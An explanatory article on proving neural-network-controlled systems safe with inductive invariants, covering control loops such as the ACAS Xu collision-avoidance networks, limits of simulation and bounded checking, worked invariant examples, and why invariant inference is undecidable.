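# Invariant inference for proving neural-controlled systems safe

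## What is a neural-controlled system, and why is testing not enough to show it safe?

A neural-controlled system is a machine or program in which a neural network repeatedly chooses the next action. The network reads the state of the system and picks an action, the system moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. Researchers have built such systems to steer cars, keep aircraft apart, dose antibiotics and control how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Proving such a system safe means showing that it never enters a state its designers have forbidden, however long it runs. Testing cannot show this, and neither can a proof about the network alone, but an invariant can. An invariant is a set of states that includes every starting state, includes no forbidden state, and that the system cannot leave once inside.

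### The control loop

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write the loop as two equations:

u = N(x)

x′ = P(x, u)

Here x is the current state (a list of numbers), N is the network, and u is the action it outputs. P is the plant, meaning everything the network controls, and x′ is the next state. At the next step, x′ becomes the current state and both equations apply again.

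For example, Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft, the intruder. Its designers had computed a huge table of advisories, and researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table at about a thousandth of its size. Once a second, the system takes in the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two inputs determine which of the 45 networks is used. That network picks one of five advisories: a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which asks for no turn. Both aircraft move for a second, and the system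 then takes in new inputs based on their new positions and headings.

### States, runs and safety

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) models such a loop as a transition system with three parts: a set S of states, a set I of initial states inside S, and a relation T that contains the pair (x, x′) whenever the system can move from x to x′ in one step. For the aircraft, a state consists of both aircraft's positions and velocities, the time to loss of vertical separation, and the previous advisory, which is included because the next step depends on it. Bak and Tran count a state as initial if the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the range in which the system operates.

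A state counts as bad if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. A run is a finite sequence of states x₁, x₂, …, xₙ that begins in I, with each pair of consecutive states in T. A state is reachable if some run arrives at it. The safety property is that no reachable state is bad. A single run that ends in a bad state refutes this property, but a proof has to cover every run.

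Safety in this sense requires only that the system never reach a bad state. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, built a network that chooses a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin every twelve hours from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. A state is bad if the concentration exceeds a fixed limit, above which the drug can damage the kidneys. A controller that never gave a dose would be safe by this definition but would leave the infection untreated. Requirements that something good eventually happens are called liveness properties and need separate arguments.

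T is a relation, and for good reason: one state may have several successors. In Bak and Tran's model the intruder flies straight at constant speed, so the present state and the advisory fix the next state. Let the intruder turn, and the same state with the same advisory leads to many next states, one for each manoeuvre. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, give the general form:

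next(x) = { x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ, for every ε in E }

F describes how the plant moves by itself, B describes how the network's output u(x) acts on it, and δ is the length of a time step. The set E contains the possible disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and each ε in E gives one successor. T specifies which successors are possible, but not how likely they are. A safety proof therefore has to hold for every choice of disturbance, as if an opponent were choosing. Researchers in the field call this kind of choice "demonic", as Abate (2025) does in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*.

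### What a network verifier settles

Most of the networks in this literature are ReLU networks. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies the rectified linear unit, max(0, y), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. In a toy example from Amir and colleagues, the input (1, 3) gives the sums 18 and −3, the ReLUs turn these into 18 and 0, and the output is 54. Each neuron either passes on its sum or outputs zero, and once we know which neurons output zero, the whole network is a linear function. The problem is the number of cases, since each of the aircraft networks has 300 neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

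A network verifier is a program that checks a property for all inputs in a region at once. The user supplies a precondition P on the input and a condition Q on the output, where Q describes the behaviour that must not occur. The verifier searches for an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. If one exists, the verifier returns SAT (satisfiable) with x as a counterexample. If none exists, it returns UNSAT, and the desired property holds throughout the region. Newcomers often find this convention confusing because UNSAT is the desired answer. For example, suppose the toy network's output should always exceed 5. Then P allows every input and Q is "the output is at most 5". The verifier returns SAT with the input (0, −1), for which the output is 0.

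Schilling and Zimmermann recall that the question is NP-complete when linear constraints restrict the inputs and outputs, so an algorithm can always settle it, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. In practice, verifiers have improved a lot. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the 2026 edition of this annual competition ranked thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN first, and that its benchmarks included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The aircraft networks are a standing benchmark with 186 queries. The competition allows 116 seconds for each query, whereas some took days and others never finished when researchers first posed them.

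### From one good decision to a loop

Researchers check, for example, that the system built from the aircraft networks commands a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this property covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. But it doesn't show how far the aircraft gets in one second of turning, or what the system advises a second later, when the inputs have changed and it may be using a different network.

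Bak and Tran tried to prove the whole loop safe but found collisions, even though they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that never manoeuvres. In one case, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is slow and the intruder still hits it. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system steers it back. A third collision comes 159 seconds into the encounter. A few seconds before it, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −π to π. Both values describe the same direction, so the network's input jumps even though the aircraft's motion is continuous. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump is the root cause.

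Small errors can also cause failures, because each action changes the next input. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. On a benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from one recorded moment of human driving, the models' plans for a turn succeed in 86–95% of cases. When the same models drive by themselves in photorealistic simulators, they pass only 9–68% of the turns, even though the rule for passing is more lenient. The recorded moments all lie on or near a human driver's path, but a model that drives by itself soon reaches positions the human never occupied. Inside junctions, one model's plans stray more than a metre from the human path on 2–3% of frames when it plans from the human's positions, and on 12% when it plans from its own. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entry to the junction, toward the side on which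 a model is weak, makes that model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passes.

A little arithmetic shows when errors grow. Say that each decision adds at most ε to the system's deviation from its intended path, and that one turn of the loop multiplies the deviation already there by L. After k steps the deviation is at most

ε·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

If ε is one centimetre and L is 0.9, the bound on the accumulated error never exceeds ten centimetres. If L is 1.1, the bound passes eleven metres after fifty steps. The network's decisions are equally good in both cases. Only L differs, and because it depends on both the network and the plant, a query about the network alone cannot determine it. Gao and colleagues saw both patterns. On straight road, most models steer a drifting car back, but inside a junction the same kind of error can grow until the car leaves the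 road.

A learned controller's errors can compound even in a forgiving plant, where disturbances die out by themselves. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed such plants for which any smooth, deterministic controller that learns only from an expert's recordings makes far larger errors in operation than on those recordings. The ratio between the two grows exponentially with the number of steps. This is a worst-case result, and they also showed that plain imitation avoids the problem if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

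### What simulation and bounded checking establish

If testing single decisions is not enough, we can simulate whole runs. A run that ends in a bad state shows that the system is unsafe, at least for the model of the plant used in the simulation, but a run that ends well shows only that this one run is harmless.

Bak and Tran measured how often unsafe runs turn up in random simulations of the aircraft system, which they already knew was unsafe. They simulated 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation, and repeated this a hundred times for each of two kinds of encounter. When both aircraft stayed at the same height, a batch of 1.5 million contained 17.07 unsafe runs on average, about one in 88,000. When their heights converged, the average was 0.07, or seven unsafe runs in 150 million, so at least 93 of the hundred batches contained none. From one of those batches,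 an engineer could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than two such encounters in a million are unsafe (if none of n runs is unsafe, the bound is roughly 3/n). The conclusion would be correct, but the system would still be unsafe, and the bound would apply only to encounters drawn in the same way as the simulated ones.

Random sampling also missed the extreme cases. In all the simulated collisions with converging heights, the controlled aircraft flew at 343 feet per second or less. Bak and Tran's method, which works backward from the bad states, found a collision at 964 feet per second. The same problem occurs in other systems. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a controller that performed very well on average, but only verification revealed that it was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts of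 wind could make it fail.

Bounded checking determines whether any run of at most k steps, from any initial state and under any disturbance, reaches a bad state, so the result doesn't depend on which runs are sampled, as it does in testing. To do this with a network verifier, one chains together k copies of the network, with the plant's rule between each copy and the next, so that each copy's output affects the next copy's input. Amir and colleagues compare this to verifying a much larger network. For the 159-second encounter, the chain would have 159 copies of 300 neurons each, or nearly 48,000 neurons. An UNSAT result proves that no run reaches a bad state within k steps.

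Tools can handle only modest values of k. Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools on twelve standard problems with horizons of 10 to 50 steps. The requirements hold in eight of these problems. Their own tool, CLIPPER, proved six of the eight, and no tool proved the other two, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. These failures do not show that the two systems are unsafe. The tools reason with sets of states somewhat larger than the true ones, so an inconclusive result may only mean that the sets were too large.

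Faster tools will raise k, but a check of k steps can still miss a later failure. A check of 158 one-second steps would miss the collision after 159 seconds. If a system had only finitely many states, say M, checking M − 1 steps would be enough to show it safe, because the shortest run to a bad state never visits a state twice. But positions, speeds and drug concentrations are real numbers, so no such M exists for them. Abate gives this as one reason why most standard model checkers, programs that verify a system by exploring its states exhaustively, do not carry over to physical systems.

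Some systems run for a limited time because a mission ends or a battery runs out. The controller from Sirman and colleagues has no such limit. It gives a dose every twelve hours for as long as treatment lasts, so their safety theorem has to hold for any number of doses. Checking the first k doses is not enough, because the patient may need dose k + 1. The proof has to use a finite argument to cover runs of any length.

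## What is an invariant, and why does it prove safety?

An invariant proves safety because every run starts inside it, no step leaves it, and the bad states are outside it. Confirming that a set is an invariant only requires checking single steps, so a finite argument can cover a controller that keeps giving doses with no fixed end.

### One definition in two forms

Amir and colleagues describe an invariant as a division of the state space. Take a transition system with states S, initial states I and steps T, and split S into two sets, S₁ and S₂, so that each state is in exactly one of them. The split proves safety if

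- every initial state is in S₁,
- every bad state is in S₂, and
- no step in T leads from a state in S₁ to a state in S₂.

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use statements about states where Amir and colleagues use sets. Init means that the state is initial, Safe means that it is not bad, and Next means that the system can step from the present state to a given next one. Inv is the proposed invariant, and Inv′ is the same statement about the next state. Three implications have to hold for all states:

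1. Init ⇒ Inv
2. Inv and Next ⇒ Inv′
3. Inv ⇒ Safe

The two forms are equivalent if S₁ is the set of states for which Inv is true and S₂ is the set of all other states. The first implication then means that every initial state is in S₁. The second means that a step that starts in S₁ also ends in S₁, and therefore not in S₂. The third means that every state in S₁ is safe, so any bad states must be in S₂. Zhou and Tripakis say the second condition is the hardest to check, and it is the only one that involves the network.

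The proof of safety is an induction on the length of a run. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be a run of any length. Its first state is initial, so x₁ is in S₁. Suppose that xₖ is in S₁. The step from xₖ to xₖ₊₁ cannot end in S₂, so xₖ₊₁ is also in S₁. Every state of the run is therefore in S₁, and none is bad. The proof also holds for systems in which a gust of wind or a turning intruder gives one state many successors, because the condition on steps applies to every pair in T.

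Steps from S₂ to S₁ are harmless, and the proof doesn't involve them. The formula in Amir and colleagues' paper forbids only steps from S₁ to S₂, although their statement that no transition leads from one set to the other sounds like a ban in both directions. A two-way ban would rule out some safe systems. Suppose a machine never has an accident, but its model includes a step from each bad state to an initial state because an operator would reset the machine after any accident. Every possible split puts the initial states in S₁ and the bad states in S₂, so every split has a step from S₂ to S₁ and would fail the two-way test.

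### An example to work by hand

Consider a system whose state is a single number x ≥ 0. Its controller is a network with two ReLU neurons,

N(x) = 1 − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 1.5·ReLU(x − 3),

and its plant adds the network's output to the state:

x′ = x + N(x).

The initial states are the numbers from 0 to 1, written [0, 1], and a state is bad if x ≥ 4. Because x is never negative, the first neuron always passes its input on. The second outputs zero until x exceeds 3. The loop therefore follows one of two linear rules:

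x′ = 1 + 0.5x, if x ≤ 3

x′ = 2x − 3.5, if x > 3

Under the first rule, the distance between x and 2 halves at every step, so a run from 0 goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Under the second rule, the distance between x and 3.5 doubles. From 3.6 the system goes to 3.7, 3.9 and then 4.3, which is bad. From 3.4 it goes to 3.3, 3.1 and then 2.7, where the first rule applies and moves x towards 2. The network is therefore a good controller for low values of x but a dangerous one for values above 3.5, so we need to know whether a run from [0, 1] can ever go above 3.5.

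The set [0, 3] is an invariant. It contains [0, 1], and it contains no number as large as 4. Only the first rule applies inside it, and 1 + 0.5x rises from 1 at x = 0 to 2.5 at x = 3, so every step from [0, 3] ends between 1 and 2.5, which is still in [0, 3]. All three conditions hold, so the system is safe forever. Simulating a million steps would only show that those steps are safe. The system can also step from 3.2 to 2.9, which is a step from S₂ to S₁, but this doesn't affect the proof.

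Each of the three conditions is necessary, and a set can fail any one of them while meeting the other two:

| Set of states | Contains every initial state | No step leaves it | Contains no bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 3] | yes | yes | yes |
| the single state 2 | no | yes | yes |
| [0, 1] | yes | no: 1 goes to 1.5 | yes |
| all x ≥ 0 | yes | yes | no |

### Origins in program proof

The example is in effect a one-line program that repeats x := x + N(x) forever, and the method for proving it safe comes from research on programs with loops. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces the idea to a talk that Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in 1949. Turing proposed that a programmer write down "definite assertions" that someone else can check one at a time and that together show that the program is correct. He demonstrated this on a routine that computes factorials by repeated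 addition, though he did not state invariants for its two loops.

Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, turned the idea into a formal method, for which he credited earlier work by Perlis and Gorn. He drew a program as a flowchart and attached a statement to each connection between commands. The proof must show, for every command, that if the statement on the way in is true, so is the statement on the way out. Induction on the number of commands executed then shows that each statement is true whenever the program reaches it. Floyd also saw that if the programmer supplies a statement at each entrance and at one point in every innermost loop, a computer can work out the remaining statements and try to prove them all.

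Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, moved the method from flowcharts to program text. His rule for loops is that if one pass through the loop preserves a statement, then any number of passes preserves it. Hoare's example divides x by y by repeated subtraction. The remainder r starts at x and the quotient q at 0, and each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The statement x = r + y·q stays true after every pass. When dividing 17 by 5, the pair (r, q) goes from (17, 0) to (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5q equals 17 each time. The loop stops when r is smaller than y, and the statement then guarantees that q and r are the correct quotient and remainder.

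Hoare was interested in what a program has computed when it stops. A controller may never stop, and every state it passes through must be safe. *Adequate Proof Principles for Invariance and Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1984) treats requirements of this kind for programs made of several processes that run side by side. The processes can take turns in many orders, much as a disturbance can push a plant in many directions. To prove that a statement always holds, one checks that every atomic instruction (one that no other process can interrupt) preserves it, whichever process executes it. Manna and Pnueli called this principle a natural extension of the method for sequential programs.

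Neural networks can have a loop of their own, even without a plant. A recurrent network stores some values after reading each input and uses them when it reads the next. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) gives an example that keeps one number in memory, starting at zero. At each step, the network adds an input between −3 and 3 to the memory, replaces a negative result with zero, then outputs the result and stores it. To check whether the output can reach 16 within five steps, the paper counts the time t as part of the state and uses the invariant that the memory at step t is at most 3(t − 1). This is true at the start, when t = 1 and the memory is zero. Each step adds at most 3 to the memory and 1 to t, so the bound remains true. The output at step t is therefore at most 3t, which is 15 at step five, so it cannot reach 16. A verifier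 could also check this on five copies of the network chained together, but that chain grows with the number of steps, while the invariant argument only needs to examine one step.

### True statements and inductive statements

In the worked example, the safety requirement "x is below 4" is true in every state of every run, but it doesn't work as the invariant. It describes the set [0, 4), the numbers from 0 up to but not including 4. This set contains every initial state and no bad state, but the proof fails because the system can step from 3.8 to 4.1, which is outside the set.

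The system is nonetheless safe, because no run from [0, 1] ever reaches 3.8. The condition on steps applies to every state in the proposed set, including states the system can't reach. A statement is inductive if no step leads from a state where it is true to one where it is false. If an inductive statement is true of the initial states, it is true of every reachable state. The converse does not hold, since "x is below 4" is true of every reachable state but is not inductive. Testing whether a statement is inductive only requires looking at single steps, whereas finding out whether it is true of all reachable states requires knowing something about whole runs.

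Papers define "invariant" differently, which adds to the confusion. Zhou and Tripakis call any statement that is true of all reachable states an invariant, so "x is below 4" is an invariant and [0, 3] is an inductive invariant. Jacoby and colleagues require an invariant to be true initially and remain true after every step, and they treat the exclusion of bad states as a further condition. A proof of safety needs all three conditions under either definition.

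*Learning the Boundary of Inductive Invariants* (Feldman, Sagiv and colleagues, 2021) calls a pair such as 3.8 and 4.1 a counterexample to induction. The pair shows that the proposed set is not an invariant, but it does not prove that the system is unsafe, even if the second state is bad. When the second state is bad, the system is unsafe if some run from an initial state reaches the first state, and the check on single steps does not determine whether one does.

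The remedy is to propose a stronger statement, one that is true of fewer states. Induction can't prove "x is below 4", but it can prove the stronger statement "x is at most 3". Although a stronger claim is usually harder to prove, in an induction the claim is also the assumption from which each step starts, so a stronger claim leaves fewer starting states to check. Assuming that x is at most 3 rules out 3.8, for example, which assuming only that x is below 4 does not.

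Removing the states that step directly into a bad state is not enough to produce an invariant. In the example, these are the states from 3.75 up to 4, and removing them leaves [0, 3.75). This set is not an invariant either, because the system can step from 3.7 to 3.9, which is outside the set.

With more than one variable, the missing fact is often about a variable that the safety requirement doesn't mention. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives a small program in which x and y both start at 1. Each pass adds 1 to x and adds the old value of x to y, so y takes the values 1, 2, 4, 7, .... The claim to prove, that y is always at least 1, is true but not inductive, because the state x = −1, y = 1 satisfies it and the next value of y is 0. In a real run x is never negative, but the claim doesn't include that fact. The statement x ≥ 0 is inductive by itself, and together with y ≥ 1 it forms an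 invariant.

Likewise, "the car has not hit the wall" is not an invariant, because it is true of a car driving at full speed one metre from the wall and false a moment later. An invariant that proves the car safe has to relate its speed to its distance from the wall, for example by requiring that the car can still brake in time.

In Bradley's example, we can prove the fact about x first, then use it to prove the fact about y. Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli's textbook recommends this piecemeal approach wherever it works, but Bradley shows that it can fail by changing one line of the program so that each pass adds the old y to x as well as the old x to y. Now neither x ≥ 0 nor y ≥ 1 is inductive by itself, because a negative value of one variable can make the next value of the other too small. Together they are inductive, because both variables take the sum x + y as their next value, and that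 sum is at least 1 if x is at least 0 and y is at least 1. Using each fact to prove the other is sound rather than circular because both are true at the start and each pass preserves the pair.

Such difficulties are normal. Somenzi and Bradley, in *IC3*, write that induction on the safety requirement itself is bound to fail outside a classroom, and that the development of safety checking has essentially been the study of what to do when it fails. Manna and Pnueli (1995), in *Invariance*, describe finding a stronger, inductive statement as the creative step in the method.

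### The smallest and the largest invariant

How much stronger should the statement be? There are limits in both directions, and in the worked example one can calculate them.

After k steps, the initial interval [0, 1] has become [2 − 2·2⁻ᵏ, 2 − 2⁻ᵏ]. These intervals are [0, 1], [1, 1.5], [1.5, 1.75] and so on. Each begins where the one before it ends, so their union, the reachable set, is [0, 2).

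This set is itself an invariant, as is the reachable set of any safe system. It contains the initial states, because a run may consist of a single state. No step leaves it, because extending a run by one step gives another run. It contains no bad state, because the system is safe. It is also the smallest invariant, since the induction proof shows that any invariant contains every state of every run.

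The largest invariant is the set of all states from which the system can never reach a bad state. In the example, the system stays at 3.5 if it starts there, and it moves towards 2 if it starts anywhere below 3.5. If it starts above 3.5, it eventually reaches 4 or beyond, although this takes six steps from 3.51. The largest invariant is therefore [0, 3.5].

If a system is safe, the states from which it cannot reach a bad state form an invariant. This set contains all the initial states, because no initial state of a safe system can lead to a bad one. It contains no bad states, because a system in a bad state has already reached one in zero steps. No step leads out of the set, because if the system could reach a bad state after the step, it could also reach one from the state before it, which would then not be in the set. No invariant can be larger, because a run that starts in an invariant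 stays in it and so never reaches a bad state.

In Somenzi and Bradley's terms, the reachable set is the strongest possible strengthening of the safety requirement, and the largest invariant is the weakest. Traditional model checkers compute either the reachable set, by working forward from the initial states, or the largest invariant, by working backward from the bad ones. Feldman and colleagues point out that the two directions are symmetric. Reversing every step and swapping the initial states with the bad ones puts S₂ in the place of S₁, and the complement of any invariant of the original system is an invariant of the reversed one.

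Every invariant contains the smallest one and lies inside the largest, but not every set between the two is an invariant. For example, the union of [0, 2) and [3, 3.2] is not an invariant, because the system steps from 3.2 to 2.9, which is outside the union. The example has infinitely many invariants, since [0, c] is one for every c from 2 to 3.5.

It can make sense to choose an invariant between the two extremes. Suppose that a disturbance can add or subtract up to 0.5 at each step. A step from [0, 3] then ends between 0.5 and 3, so [0, 3] is still an invariant. Each extreme stops being an invariant, because the disturbance can push the system from 1.9 to 2.45, which is outside [0, 2), and from 3.5 to 4, which is bad.

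The extremes can also be much harder to write down. Feldman and colleagues give an example with n variables, each true or false and all true at the start. Some of them, including the first, form a group J. A step can move a "false" from one variable in J to another, turn two false variables in J true, or set the variables outside J to anything. In the only bad state, the first variable is false and all the others are true. "Every variable in J is true" is an invariant, since no step creates a "false" inside J when there is none. This short invariant proves safety because it excludes the bad state, where the first variable is false. The largest invariant is "an even number of variables in J are false." Written as a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative fixes the values of some variables, it grows exponentially with the size of J. When J has 30 variables, the list has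 2²⁹ entries, more than 500 million.

A system is safe exactly when it has an invariant. The reachable set of a safe system is always an invariant, and any invariant proves its system safe. Feldman and colleagues state this equivalence for systems with finitely many true-or-false variables, where each set of states has a formula that describes it. The equivalence also holds for real-valued states if any set can count as an invariant, but some of those sets have no finite description, because all formulas fit in a single endless list and there are more sets of real numbers than entries in such a list.

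Naming the reachable set without calculating it doesn't help either, because proving that it contains no bad state is the original problem. In the worked example, the calculation was easy because a single linear rule governed every run from an initial state. For a network with hundreds of neurons and a plant with several variables, people instead look for a set between the extremes that has a short description and a step condition they can check. It might be a box, a set defined by a few inequalities, or the region where some function (a barrier certificate) is at most zero. Such a set may be hard to find even when it exists, and as Amir and colleagues note, no algorithm can find one for every safe system.

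## Why can no algorithm find an invariant for every safe system?

A neural network in a loop can carry out any computation. An algorithm that found an invariant for every safe system could therefore determine whether any given computer program ever stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that the obstacle exists even without complicated physics, when the plant only returns the network's output as the next state.

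### A computer with two counters

Their proof uses a very simple kind of computer, the two-counter machine. It has a numbered list of instructions and two counters, c₀ and c₁, which hold whole numbers and never go below zero. Both counters start at zero, and the machine starts on line 0. The last line is STOP. Every other line holds one of three instructions:

- INC(i) adds 1 to counter i and moves to the next line.
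- DEC(i) subtracts 1 from counter i, unless it is already zero, and moves to the next line.
- JZ(i, m) jumps to line m if counter i is zero, and otherwise moves to the next line.

Three numbers, (pc, c₀, c₁), describe the machine completely at any moment, where pc is the number of the current line. Take this machine:

0: INC(0)

1: JZ(1, 0)

2: STOP

The machine goes from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0). Counter 1 is zero, so line 1 sends the machine back to line 0, and the run continues with (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0) and so on forever. If line 1 were JZ(0, 0), the machine would test counter 0 instead. That counter holds 1, so the machine would not jump and would stop after two steps.

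The answer is easy to see here, but no algorithm gives it for every machine. Marvin Minsky's 1967 textbook shows that two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so the halting problem for these machines is as hard as it is for programs in general, where no algorithm solves it. Suppose that an algorithm H could determine for every program whether it stops. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever", so H would be wrong about D in either case.

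### Building the machine from ReLUs

To imitate a two-counter machine, a network has to take in (pc, c₀, c₁) and output the three numbers that come next. Because these are whole numbers, a few ReLUs can test exactly whether a given line ℓ is the current one:

a = ReLU(1 − ReLU(pc − ℓ) − ReLU(ℓ − pc))

If pc equals ℓ, both inner terms are zero and a is 1. Otherwise pc and ℓ differ by at least 1, so the inner terms add up to at least 1 and a is 0.

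A few more neurons then carry out the instruction. For instructions that use counter 0, the new values are as follows, with z = ReLU(a − c₀):

| Instruction on line ℓ | New line number | New value of counter 0 |
|---|---|---|
| INC(0) | pc + a | c₀ + a |
| DEC(0) | pc + a | ReLU(c₀ − a) |
| JZ(0, m) | pc + a + (m − ℓ − 1)·z | c₀ |

If a is 0, nothing in the table changes. If a is 1, INC adds 1, and DEC subtracts 1 without going below zero. In the last row, z is 1 only if line ℓ is current and the counter is zero. When z is 1, the new line number is ℓ + 1 + (m − ℓ − 1) = m. If the counter holds 1 or more, z is 0 and the machine moves to line ℓ + 1.

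A machine with k lines needs k − 1 such groups of neurons, one for each line except STOP. They all run at once, but only the group for the current line changes anything. The output layer adds up the groups' outputs and subtracts k − 2 copies of the input, which leaves the new values. In the example, where k is 3 and the input is (1, 1, 0), the group for line 0 outputs (1, 1, 0) and the group for line 1 outputs (0, 1, 0). Their sum minus one copy of the input is (0, 1, 0), which is the correct next state. On the STOP line no group changes anything, so the state stays the same.

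For the rest of the system, the plant's rule is P(x, u) = u, the only initial state is (0, 0, 0), and a state is bad if pc is the number of the STOP line. We call these states bad only to turn halting into a safety question. Each turn of the loop performs one step of the machine, so the loop reaches a bad state exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that decided safety for every neural-controlled system would decide the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

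The proof needs only an ordinary network with integer weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Schilling and Zimmermann also built a version with a single hidden layer by setting the six layers side by side, so that each pass through the loop does the work of one layer. One step of the machine then takes seven passes, and a 1 that circulates among seven extra values marks when the step is complete. The hidden layer in this version is wide, and the number of inputs and outputs grows with the machine. They describe the value of their proof as mainly pedagogical, since Siegelmann and Sontag had obtained a similar result in 1991 for networks that run without a time limit.

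"Undecidable" means that no single procedure can decide safety for every system. Each system is still either safe or unsafe, and some are easy to prove safe, like the small system from the last section, which took only a few lines. Others are much harder. For example, a two-counter machine can check the even numbers 4, 6, 8, … in order and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. The loop built from this machine is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

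The difficulty is in confirming that a system is safe. If a system with one initial state is unsafe, simulating it will eventually show this. For a whole region of initial states, a program can work with sets. A ReLU network turns a polyhedron, a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, into a finite union of polyhedra. If the plant does the same, the program can compute the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on, and check each set for bad states. Schilling and Zimmermann extended this to a wider class of plants, including those that switch between several linear rules, as models of adaptive cruise control do. Given enough time, a program can therefore detect every unsafe system of this kind, but none can confirm every safe one, because running it alongside the search for bad states would decide safety, which is undecidable.

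### Safe systems without an expressible invariant

The reachable set of a safe system is always an invariant, but a program can only search among sets it can write down. *Decidability of Inferring Inductive Invariants* (Padon, Immerman and colleagues, 2016) therefore distinguishes between asking whether a system is safe and asking whether it has an invariant in a given language. A language here is a collection of possible invariants, such as all boxes or all formulas of a certain form. An invariant in the language proves that the system is safe, but a safe system may have no invariant in that language.

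Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation*. A point starts at (1, 0) in the plane, and each step rotates it about the origin by roughly 63.4 degrees, an angle for which it never returns to an earlier position. The point always stays on the circle of radius 1, so the circle is an invariant that excludes points such as (3, 3). But suppose invariants must be polygons. Only finitely many points of a polygon, all of them corners, are at its maximum distance from the origin. Repeated rotation takes such a corner to infinitely many positions at that distance, so it eventually lands outside the polygon. No polygon is therefore an invariant. Fijalkow and colleagues note that finite unions of polyhedra fail too, because the only such union that contains its own boundary, includes the starting point and is invariant is the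 whole plane, which excludes nothing.

A larger language would include the circle, but no language whose candidates a program can list and check contains an invariant for every safe system. Suppose one did. Given any of the loops built from counter machines, a program could alternate between simulating one more step and checking one more candidate. If the system is unsafe, the simulation eventually reaches a bad state. If it is safe, the program eventually finds an invariant. The program would always stop with the right answer, so it would decide the halting problem, which no program can do. The same argument applies to any larger language that a program can list and check, so extending the language to cover one missed system still leaves others out.

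One can try to avoid this limit by choosing a language that describes every reachable set. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, discusses such a language for programs that compute with whole numbers. Its formulas can state that the program reaches a given state after some number of steps. Every safe program then has an invariant in the language, but no algorithm can check every candidate. Checking can be undecidable in simpler languages too. For systems that a certain restricted logic can describe, *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) explains that an algorithm can always check candidates of the form "for all elements, …", but proves that checking is undecidable for candidates of the form "for all elements there exist others such that …".

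### Searching within one language

A tool that searches only for polyhedral invariants cannot prove every safe system safe. Shoham (2018) points out in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants* that the undecidability of safety does not rule out a tool that finds a polyhedral invariant whenever one exists and reports when none does, because even a safe system may have no invariant of this kind. The undecidability of finding invariants therefore needs a separate proof for each language in which they are expressed.

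Polyhedra have been the best-known case since 1978, when Cousot and Halbwachs proposed heuristics for finding polyhedral invariants. Such heuristics can miss an invariant that exists. Monniaux (2018), in *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems*, showed that no algorithm can always find an existing polyhedral invariant for programs that may test a quadratic condition. The proof adds two variables, a clock t and a sum y, to a counter machine. Each step adds 1 to t and then adds the new t to y, so the points (t, y), starting with (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 6), lie on a parabola. The program can continue only from a point on the parabola, and it goes to a bad state from any point below it. Real runs never leave the parabola, so the program is safe whether or not the machine halts.

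A polyhedron can prove this if and only if the machine halts. If the machine halts, its run consists of finitely many points, and the smallest polyhedron containing them is an invariant. The polyhedron also contains points outside the run, such as (2, 3.5), which is halfway between (1, 1) and (3, 6), but these lie above the parabola, where the program cannot take a step. If the machine never halts, a polyhedral invariant would have to contain infinitely many points of the parabola. A polyhedron has finitely many faces, so its lower edge eventually becomes a straight line, while the parabola keeps curving upward. Part of the polyhedron therefore lies below the parabola, and the program steps from there to a bad state.

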